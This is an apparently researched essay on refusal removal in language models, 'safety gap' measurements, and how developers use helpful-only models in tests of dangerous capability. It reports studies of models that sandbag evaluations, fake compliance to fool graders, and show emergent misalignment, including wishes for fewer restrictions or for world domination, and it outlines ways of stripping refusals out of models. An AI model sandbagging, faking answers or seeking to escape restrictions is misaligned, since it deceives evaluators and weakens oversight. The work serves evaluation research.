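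The experiment did not change the weights, so neither new training nor damage from removing the refusals can explain the result. Internal measurements also support it, at least for Llama. On questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 without answer options and just under 0.04 with them. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03. When the team removed the refusal direction during the multiple-choice test, Llama's choice of letter hardly changed, which suggests that the direction carries no part of the answer. The difference between the formats was much weaker in Qwen, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

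However, recognising the right option among four is easier than producing it from memory, so a model could do well on multiple-choice questions and still write poor answers without the options. Both models are also small by current standards, so the result needs checking across a wider range of sizes.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested a much wider range of models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested two families of open-weight assistants before and after removing their refusals. The Llama-3 models had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and the Qwen-2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion.

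Ideally they would have asked realistic, dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = proxy accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without refusals − effective dangerous capability with refusals

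Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, and used likelihood-based scoring so that refusals wouldn't lower it. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first token. Suppose it assigns 90% to the start of an apology, 6% to the letter B, 2% to C and 1% each to A and D. If it were allowed to write a response, it would probably refuse. The testers compare only the four letters and record the most probable one, B, as the model's answer. This lets them compare a model's accuracy with and without refusals on equal terms.

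The team measured the compliance rate with 1,111 openly dangerous questions, written by an AI model, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automated grader judged whether each reply complied. Nobody checked whether the replies were correct.

The team removed refusals in two main ways. They either retrained the model on a small number of examples, far too few to teach it biology, or edited the weights to suppress a refusal direction, following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. The table gives the biology results for the editing method, except for the largest Llama model, which the team could only retrain. The last column applies the formula to the figures in each row.

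| Assistant | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.66 |
| Llama 405B (retrained) | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.41 |
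| Qwen 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.65 |

In the Llama family, accuracy rose with model size from about 55% to 85%. Editing the models to remove refusals never changed a model's accuracy by more than two percentage points in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This fits the suppression hypothesis, which predicts that removing refusals makes a model much more willing to answer without changing what it knows.

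According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, the Llama models typically complied with under 5% of requests before their refusals were removed and up to 95% afterwards. The individual results vary more. As released, two 70B versions of Llama complied with 18% and 39% of the biology requests, and the Qwen assistants complied with 20% to 75%. After removal, several models complied with 98% or more.

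Even retraining on harmless conversations, some of which contained refusals, raised compliance in every Llama model. In the 8B model, compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 86%, while accuracy stayed at 73%. This training probably didn't teach the model any hazardous knowledge, so the model must have had that knowledge while it was still refusing.

Retraining typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with Llama 8B falling from 93% to 70%. The editing method left quality within two points of the original in every model except a small Qwen assistant, which lost five. A tester who had only the retrained models might have blamed refusal training for poor answers that the retraining had caused. Multiple-choice accuracy barely fell in the retrained models, so it is a poor guide to how well a model writes out an answer.

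Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The largest models do have wider gaps than the smallest, but the increase isn't steady, and much of it comes from differences in compliance. Qwen's gap grows mainly because the small assistants refused little even before their refusals were removed. Llama's gap is widest at 8B in the table, partly because the 70B model was already more compliant and the 405B model had its refusals removed by a different method.

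### A worked example

Holding compliance fixed shows what greater knowledge contributes on its own. The following is illustrative arithmetic and does not describe any particular model. Suppose a small model has 55% accuracy and a large one 85%, and that both comply with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% afterwards:

small model: (0.55 × 0.95) − (0.55 × 0.05) ≈ 0.50

large model: (0.85 × 0.95) − (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

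These figures include lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, the small model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing and the large one 80%. The correction shrinks the small model's gap by more than a quarter, to 0.36, and the large one's by only about 6%, to 0.72.

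Even this may be too generous, because a test-taker can often do better than chance by studying the options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions (31.81%) correctly when shown only the answer options. A model with no hazardous knowledge that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score about 49%.

| Score credited to guessing | Gap for the small model | Gap for the large model |
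|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 49% | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The bottom row is a pessimistic limit. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model sometimes infers the missing question from the answer options, which can require knowledge of the subject. A very small model may also be worse at using such clues than the three models in that test. The large model's gap remains under any of these assumptions, but the small model's gap could be mostly an effect of the test format.

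### Weak points in the formula

Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that the two are independent. But a model might comply mainly with requests it can answer well, or mainly with those it can't. Such a relationship makes little difference when compliance is close to 0% or 100%. If accuracy is 85%, the share of questions that a model both answers and gets right is between 80% and 85% at 95% compliance, and between 0% and 5% at 5% compliance. The gap in the example would therefore be between 0.75 and 0.85, however accuracy and compliance are related.

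The assumption of independence matters more for a model like the original Qwen 7B assistant, with 75% accuracy and 43% compliance. Multiplying these gives 0.32, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.43. Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant link between refusal and correct answers on the same questions, which makes the assumption reasonable for the two models they tested.

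A bigger problem is that the formula takes accuracy and compliance from different questions, using accuracy on harmless questions to stand in for accuracy on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overestimate the danger if models do worse on the dangerous questions. If the large model in the example answered only 40% of those correctly, its gap would be 0.36 instead of 0.77.

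The Toolkit study also has no scores from before the models learned to refuse. It compares a refusal-trained model with a modified copy of itself, so any knowledge the training permanently destroyed would be missing from both. The high scores rule out a wholesale loss in the larger models, but the study could not have detected a fall from, say, 90% to 85%.

Two recent studies bear on whether refusal training removes ability, though neither settles it. *Refuse without Refusal* compared safety training with and without explicit refusal statements, and found no consistent difference between the resulting models on six tests of general ability. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse. None of the three combined robust refusal, no loss of general ability and refusal behaviour that was easy to correct. Both studies concern general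 ability, so they could have missed a small loss confined to hazardous subjects.

Two model families are limited evidence for a general claim. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 had fairly simple safety training, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method affects how a model computes refusals internally. A model with more robust safety training might therefore respond differently to attempts to remove its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models with refusals removed. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI later did so for its gpt-oss models.

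### Knowledge and practical skill

For the larger Llama and Qwen models, there is strong evidence that refusal training hides knowledge rather than removing it. These models score far above guessing, removing their refusals barely changes their scores, and the methods used to remove the refusals could not have taught them the answers. Epifantsev and colleagues reached a similar result without modifying their models. The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, because guessing accounts for more of their scores. It also doesn't apply to methods designed to remove knowledge itself, such as filtering it out of the pretraining data.

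Someone trying to carry out a dangerous project would need help with choosing an approach, ordering the steps, noticing mistakes and recovering from failures. Li and colleagues warn that WMDP does not measure this kind of practical skill. Many of its biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that understands it. The questions also cannot show whether a model would give useful help at the right moment during an attack.

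Refusal training could limit a model's skill even where it leaves knowledge intact. Much of a model's ability to work through long tasks comes from practice during post-training. A model that refuses every hazardous task gets no such practice in hazardous subjects, so it may never develop the relevant skill, in which case refusals would not be hiding it. But skills learned on legitimate laboratory or programming work may carry over almost completely. WMDP scores and compliance rates cannot show which of these happens.

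Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, in which only the helpful-only versions took part, come closer to testing skill. But a helpful-only version is trained differently from the released model, so its score does not prove that the released model has the same skill and refuses to use it. Proving that would require testing the released model on a long practical task before and after removing its refusals with a method that leaves its other abilities intact.

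## How developers build and use helpful-only models

Developers of closed-weight models usually build and test a helpful-only version of the assistant, then use the results to draw conclusions about the model they release. How reliable those conclusions are depends on how closely the two models match, which depends partly on how the developer built the helpful-only one.

### Two ways to build one

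A developer can build a helpful-only model by leaving out harmlessness training, which covers refusal training and other work on safe behaviour. The model then has the same pretraining as the assistant and similar training in following instructions, reasoning and using tools. The developer can also take a model that has already learned to refuse and train it further until it complies.

A developer that leaves out refusal training avoids the damage that undoing it can cause. But the helpful-only model and the public model then have different post-training, and each stage can change the effect of the others. The helpful-only model may also come from an earlier snapshot, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for its Claude Opus 4.6 trials with human participants, because such trials take a long time. A version like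 this has missed the later training and could be weaker than the public model. It may also still refuse some requests, since some models learn to refuse during pretraining.

Developers can train compliance back into the released model, so the two versions share almost all their knowledge and skills. With this method, the extra training is the most likely source of error. Dombrowski and colleagues found that retraining typically lowered their models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points. Retraining could also raise a score if its examples contained hazardous information that the released model lacks, and a tester would then overestimate what the released model knows.

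Anthropic's published descriptions don't make clear which method it uses. In February 2026, it described its helpful-only snapshots as models with their harmlessness training removed, and in June it wrote of giving outside testers versions "without harmlessness training". Either phrase could describe either method, so a reader can't tell which kind of error to expect.

Helpful-only models have uses besides capability tests. To check how Opus 4.6 behaves, Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 conduct about 2,400 simulated investigations and score the transcripts. Anthropic presumably chose a helpful-only model because a safety-trained one might refuse to act out a malicious user. A model with fewer refusals can also pose risks inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's models and protections together, includes a separate alignment assessment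 of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

### The rule-out argument

Before testing, the developer chooses a threshold, a level of ability at which the model would add seriously to some danger. If a helpful-only model stays below the threshold despite the testers' best efforts, the released model should be below it too, because refusals can only make a model less useful to an attacker. The developer can then rule out that danger without having to show that its safeguards work. In simplified form, the argument requires that

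helpful-only score + elicitation shortfall + model difference < threshold

The elicitation shortfall is how much higher the helpful-only model would have scored with the best tools, instructions and number of attempts. The model difference is how much more capable the released model is than the helpful-only one. Nobody can observe either directly, so a careful developer leaves a margin for both.

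Anthropic's tests on long virology tasks leave a margin for error between the scores that rule out an ability and the scores that suggest it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability and a score above 80% as a positive sign of it. Suppose a helpful-only model scores 45%, but poor elicitation lowered its score by 10 points and the released model is 5 points better. The released model's true score would then be 60%, which is still below 80%. If the helpful-only model scored 70%, the same two errors would put the true score at 85%.

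The argument also assumes that the test covers the abilities an attacker would need. A low score on planning tasks would be little reassurance if the model mainly helped by diagnosing failed experiments. And the result applies only to the model as tested. A user with better tools may get more out of the released version, and anyone with the weights can train it further.

A score above a rule-out threshold means only that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic uses separate rule-in tests, with a higher bar for success, to look for positive evidence that the model has it. Even a rule-in result does not automatically determine the outcome. For Opus 4.6, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after considering all the evidence.

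A developer can also treat a model as dangerous without first determining whether it is. Anthropic says in its June card that once the necessary protections are in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less depends on the answer. The case for release then depends on showing that attackers can't reliably get around the safeguards or steal the weights, and that customers exempt from the filters are trustworthy. A helpful-only model can't provide evidence for any of this, so the developer has to test the safeguards on the finished product.

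The *Risk Report* shows how much more protection a developer needs once it can't rule out a danger. Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic, the ASL-2 protections for Claude Sonnet 4 include harmlessness training and a way for people to report weaknesses. The ASL-3 protections for Opus 4.6 add real-time filters, rewards for people who find ways past them, vetting of exempt users, and controls against theft of the weights.

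Developers of open-weight models can rely much less on safeguards. Their filters are not included with the weights, and users can remove the refusals. If the helpful-only version of an open-weight model crosses a threshold, filters and refusals cannot compensate for that after release.

### The Claude Opus 4 acquisition trial

Anthropic used a model without safeguards in a controlled trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, participants worked in groups of eight to ten and had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the assisted group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans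 with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

The trial needed a model without safeguards. The ordinary assistant's refusals would probably have left the assisted group with little more help than the control group had, so the trial would have measured the refusals instead of the model's capability. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on average as the control group. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

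The trial compared written plans, so it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in carrying one out. The groups were also small. The margin of error for the difference between two group averages, at 95% confidence, is roughly

margin = t × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and t is a multiplier that grows as the groups shrink. With nine people in each group, t is 2.12 and the margin comes to almost exactly one standard deviation.

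Suppose a control group averages 20% and an assisted group 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured uplift is 2.5 times, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 45 points. Even if the control average is exactly right, the true uplift could therefore be anywhere from 1.75 to 3.25 times. One unusually skilled participant can also shift the result. In a group of eight, someone who scores 40 points above the others raises the average by 5 points.

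A trial of this size can detect a large effect but can't measure it precisely. This imprecision matters a great deal when a developer wants to rule out a danger, because the true uplift may be well above the measured one. It matters less when the developer decides to add safeguards anyway.

### Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on cybersecurity or independent work. For its automated tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran multiple snapshots and reported the highest score among them.

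Taking the highest score is a sensible precaution when a developer wants to rule out a capability, because overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it. If the developer runs the same test on six equally capable snapshots, one will score highest by luck alone, so the maximum tends to overstate what any single model can do. This makes the reported scores less suitable for comparing one generation of models with the next, especially if the developer tested a different number of snapshots each time.

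The automated tests could rule out very little. On two long virology tasks, the model's best of five attempts scored 79% and 90%, against a mark of 80%. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it averaged 48%, while human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic reported that the model met or crossed the thresholds on all but one of its ASL-3 tests, which concern help for people with basic technical training. The company also found that its automated tests for ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, were now too easy to be useful. It therefore relied mainly on trials with people and on red teaming, in which experts look for dangerous behaviour. All of this work used the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

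In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Another trial asked experts to write a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The groups that had help from a model did as follows:

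| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in time may explain some of the difference in results. The models' results rank in exactly the same order as the time allowed, so we can't conclude from these figures that Opus 4.6 is less helpful than Opus 4.5. Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable because each control group had as much time as its assisted group.

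In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. For this trial, after further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the difficulties people would meet in a real laboratory. The change didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose average of 6.6 was above both thresholds. But a later model that averaged 3 would be below the old threshold and above the new one, so it would no longer trigger the warning.

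The argument also depends on evidence that the earlier snapshot was as capable as the released model. Anthropic compared the two on automated tests and judged their risk-relevant capabilities to be similar. In a separate experiment, its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with refusal while the model answered two sets of practical biology questions. Accuracy did not change significantly on either set, so hidden refusals were probably not lowering those scores. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not need ASL-4 protections, but warned that the margin for ruling out that need in later models was narrowing.

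### Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5

A developer can sometimes rule out a danger by comparing a new model with a more capable existing one. If the existing model is below a threshold, the new one should be too. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance beyond its most capable existing model. This kind of comparison saves a lot of testing, but it only works if the new model is no better in any respect that matters for the danger, and a model with a lower average score could still be stronger at one critical step.

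Claude Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so Anthropic couldn't use this shortcut. Its June card covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known types of weapon. CB-2 concerns new types of weapon, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and relies on safeguards to limit the risk. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models did.

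The evidence for these conclusions comes from more than one version of the model. Here are the main results from the February and June cards, with the version that produced each:

| Model and test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, automated weapons tests | Several versions, highest score reported | Met or crossed all but one ASL-3 threshold |
| Opus 4.6, expert trials and red teaming | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Some uplift, but below ASL-4 |
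| Mythos 5, chemical red teaming | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Uplift at or near specialist level in a few areas |
| Mythos 5, biological red teaming | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Faster and broader expert research |
| Mythos 5, crop disease exercise | Final model | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

In the crop disease exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the six teams included plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

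Because the task was beneficial, the final model had no reason to refuse, and the testers didn't need a helpful-only version. This avoids the problem of comparing two models, but it requires assuming that the result carries over from protecting crops to designing weapons. Anthropic calls the result the strongest evidence of CB-2 capabilities from any single test, and suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish that. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and the result would not be very surprising even if the specialists still had a modest advantage. No team worked without the model, so the estimate of the time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

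The chemical trial for Mythos 5 had an even smaller control group. Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. By the formula above, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for two groups of nine. Anthropic reports that the assisted chemists did significantly better, but a control group of three allows only a rough estimate of how much better.

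The match between the two versions of Mythos 5 is also less certain than it was for Opus 4.6. In a footnote, Anthropic says it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, although it expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but Anthropic had checked the match for Opus 4.6. The missing comparison matters little for CB-1, a threshold Anthropic already treats as crossed, but a fairly small difference between the two versions could change a close judgement on CB-2.

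Whether a model stays below a threshold also depends on how the threshold is defined. In February, Anthropic defined its upper threshold as the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which might have put the model over the February threshold. The model stayed below CB-2 because the new definition requires it to replace scarce experts, not just speed them up. Anthropic may have good reasons for focusing on the scarcest expertise, but staying below the threshold under the new definition doesn't show that a model would have done so under the old one.

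Besides ruling that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version of the same model, to restrict advanced biology research. It also acknowledged that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. When a model is only narrowly judged to be below a threshold, the case for releasing it has to depend partly on the safeguards.

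Influence campaigns are simpler to test because developers can give the same task to both the helpful-only and safety-trained versions. In Anthropic's July tests of Claude Opus 5, the helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign on its own, which supports ruling out that capability. The safety-trained version's refusals added some protection. In September, Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns.

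### What other developers disclose

Other developers have published less about the versions they test. xAI comes closest to Anthropic's practice. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives dangerous-capability results for the model "before safeguards are implemented". Grok scored 91% on the WMDP biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and completed 53% of a set of hacking challenges. Partly in response to the biology and chemistry results, xAI added filters that block requests for restricted knowledge.

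xAI doesn't explain in the card how it made this version. Elsewhere in the card, it counts refusal training as a safeguard, so the tested model may have had none. But xAI also states that results come from the final deployed model unless otherwise indicated, so it may instead have tested that model with the filters switched off. The difference probably matters little for the multiple-choice questions, since Epifantsev and colleagues found that models rarely refuse when they only have to choose a letter. It could matter more for the hacking challenges, where a refusal would count as a failure.

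xAI also reasons differently about cyberattacks. It concludes that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase the risk because its hacking score is no higher than those of the best existing models. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. It offers little reassurance if the existing models are themselves dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* addresses this by assessing both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

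For the other large developers, the Future of Life Institute's assessments give a picture of practice in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited OpenAI with assessing risks on models before it added safeguards. A later comparison by the Future of Life Institute recorded what eight developers had disclosed about their tests for biological and chemical risk:

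| Developer and model | Version tested | Conclusion or detail disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Released version, with helpful-only variants in some tests | Tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Released version in final tests | Treated as "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | Below the company's alert threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Released version in final tests | Scores, but no risk level |
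| Meta, Llama 4 | Not listed | Tests mentioned without methods |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Released version in final tests | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not listed | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not listed | None |

The table is better evidence of what outsiders could learn at the time than of what each company did, because a developer with an empty entry may still have tested a less restricted version. The OpenAI entry, for example, doesn't mention such a version, although the institute had praised the company for such tests a few months earlier. All eight models date from 2025, and OpenAI has separately tested its open-weight gpt-oss models with refusals removed.

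An early snapshot may be weaker than the released version, but the released version's refusals can hide what it could do. Developers therefore need to test both and report which one produced each result.

The disclosure gap is most serious for open-weight models, because once the weights are public, the less restricted version matters most for misuse. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released the weights of at least some of their models.

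### The case for reporting both results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish or share test results from before and after they add safeguards ("mitigations"), because policymakers need both to make informed decisions about a model.

Suppose two assistants each give useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, but without safeguards one would answer 10% and the other 90%. They look equally safe when tested as finished products, but the second is far more dangerous if someone steals the models' weights or finds a reliable way past their safeguards. A regulator who saw only the 5% figures would have no reason to ask for stronger security around the second model.

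Results from before mitigation can be just as misleading on their own, because a score of 90% could come from a model with excellent safeguards or one with none. If the score is high both before and after mitigation, the safeguards have failed. If it is low before and high after, the test was probably flawed, since safeguards should not make a model better at dangerous tasks. The testers may not have drawn out the unrestricted version's full capability, or they may have tested an early snapshot that missed important training.

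Cost is an objection, because a helpful-only version takes extra training and trials with experts are slow and expensive. Running every human trial twice would often be wasteful, since the safety-trained model would refuse and participants would learn nothing about its abilities. A developer could run the expensive trials on the helpful-only version, test the safeguards separately, and compare the two versions with inexpensive automated tests. Anthropic did roughly this for Opus 4.6, so the approach is practical for at least one large company, though it would be a heavier burden for a small developer.

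The security risk is harder to judge. A helpful-only model would be valuable to a thief, and each outside tester with access gives attackers another possible route to it. But a thief who stole the released model's weights could remove its refusals, so theft would still be dangerous if the company kept no helpful-only version. Developers can limit the extra risk by letting testers send requests to the model without giving them its weights. Anthropic already has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

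Detailed results can also be hazardous, because an attacker could learn from them exactly which steps a model helps with most and concentrate there. Bowen and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies, together with minimum standards for what companies tell the public. Testing for nuclear and radiological risks already works in a similar way. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for these risks and shares only high-level measures and guidance with the company, which does not publish the results.

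Confidential reporting protects sensitive details but prevents independent researchers from checking the developer's reasoning. The developer can publish much of what these researchers need without giving attackers useful help, including which model version it used in each test, how it made that version, how many people took part, and whether the threshold changed.

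## How helpful-only models can misstate capability

A developer can report exactly which version of a model it tested and still reach the wrong conclusion, because training a model to comply may change more than its refusals. Any side effect that lowers the helpful-only model's score weakens the rule-out argument, which relies on that score being close to the worst case. The 2026 study of helpful-only models, which also included the base-model experiments described earlier, looked for such side effects in three of Anthropic's helpful-only models and two that outsiders had made from Qwen assistants. Its researchers did the work through two research fellowships, one of them Anthropic's.

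| Helpful-only version of | Main defects |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional emergent misalignment, agreement with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Frequent refusals, regret after complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Some refusals, more sandbagging than the released model, agreement with delusions |
| Qwen3-32B (retrained) | Severe emergent misalignment, regret after complying, agreement with delusions, slanted political answers |
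| Qwen3.5-35B (edited) | Some emergent misalignment, agreement with delusions, slanted political answers |

Most of these models also kept helping with harmful requests when their instructions told them to refuse. The developers haven't published how they trained the models, so the researchers could not explain why some showed much more emergent misalignment than others.

### Leftover refusals

Leftover refusals lower a helpful-only model's score, just as they lower a base model's. Anthropic's helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and from several other tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) mentions that OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, also still refused in some subjects.

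Suppose a model would get 60% of a test right if it attempted every question, but it refuses one question in five. If it refuses at random, it scores 0.8 × 60% = 48%. That is just under the 50% threshold that Anthropic used to rule out an ability in its virology tasks for Opus 4.6, so a helpful-only model's remaining refusals could change the conclusion.

A tester who counts refusals separately can divide 48% by the share of questions attempted to recover the 60% figure. But refusals probably aren't random, since a model is more likely to refuse the most hazardous questions. Without any assumption about the refused questions, the tester knows only that the true figure lies between 48%, if the model would have failed all of them, and 68%, if it would have got them all right. To rule out the ability safely, the tester needs the higher figure to be below the threshold.

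Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee straight answers either. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 assistant refused 21% of questions about subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and gave the government's view on 72.5%. The other 6.5% of its replies did neither. The edited version never refused, but it gave the government's view 96.5% of the time, so only 3.5% of its replies were free of censorship. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed this and judged the edit a complete success.

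With reasoning switched off, the uncensored share rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, so the edit did not affect that share consistently. Politics rarely matters in a test of dangerous capability. But if a developer had trained a model to give evasive answers about biology, removing its refusals might leave the evasive answers in place, and a tester could mistake them for a lack of knowledge.

### Sandbagging and fake compliance

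A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. To measure this, the researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems, along with a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the released version, and explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy in its written reasoning. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their safety-trained counterparts, or less.

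Sandbagging lowers a capability score, but this experiment gave the model a reason to do badly, which most capability tests don't. The released version of Opus 4.5 often rejected the scenario because it recognised it as a test. It might sandbag more in a scenario that looked real, which would shrink the difference between the two versions.

A model can also appear to comply while giving a deliberately wrong answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it, and faking an answer. Some models often chose to fake. How often they did so varied unpredictably, even between models from the same developer, and did not correlate significantly with general capability (r = 0.21, p = 0.18). More capable models were better at faking, however. When the experimenters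 told models to write fake answers, all eight automated graders they tested mistook many of the fakes for real harmful answers.

Whether the error overstates or understates capability depends on how the tester marks the answers. A grader that judges whether an answer looks harmful will overstate what the model can do, while an expert who checks the facts may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. One of the eight graders came from StrongREJECT, so a high compliance rate on its requests doesn't prove that the answers are correct. The experimenters distinguish faking from sandbagging because the model is misleading a malicious user, not an evaluator, but an evaluator who sends harmful requests looks much like a malicious user.

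### Regret, agreement and ignored instructions

After complying with a harmful request, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 and the retrained Qwen model often disowned their answer if the user asked about it. This makes no difference in a test of single questions, because the tester has already recorded the answer, but it could matter in a trial where people work with the model for days. If the model withdraws correct advice or becomes reluctant to continue, participants will do worse than they would with a consistent model, and the trial will understate the danger.

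The helpful-only models' tendency to agree with delusions could also distort the results of a human trial. Someone attempting a difficult project needs to hear when the plan is wrong. A model that endorses absurd claims may also endorse a flawed plan, leaving the participant more confident but no closer to success. Scores would then be too low if experts grade the plans, but too high if they come from participants' own ratings of how much the model helped.

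The same tendency could affect work that uses a helpful-only model as a judge. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 that scored Anthropic's simulated investigations of Opus 4.6 was one of the models that validated users' delusions. The 2026 study gives developers a reason to compare a sample of such scores with human ones, though it does not show that the scores were wrong, since judging a transcript is a different task from talking to a deluded user.

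The models kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, though they could follow other instructions. This has little effect on a test of raw capability, where the tester wants the model to comply, but it matters when someone uses a helpful-only model to estimate how safe a finished product is. In its July card, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. A helpful-only model that ignores such instructions would make the product look more dangerous than it is.

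### Emergent misalignment

The retrained Qwen model often gave severely misaligned answers to a standard set of eight ordinary questions. It suggested criminal or dangerous actions, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally invented instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Training a model never to refuse might plausibly generalise to this wish, but the researchers warn that such a preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

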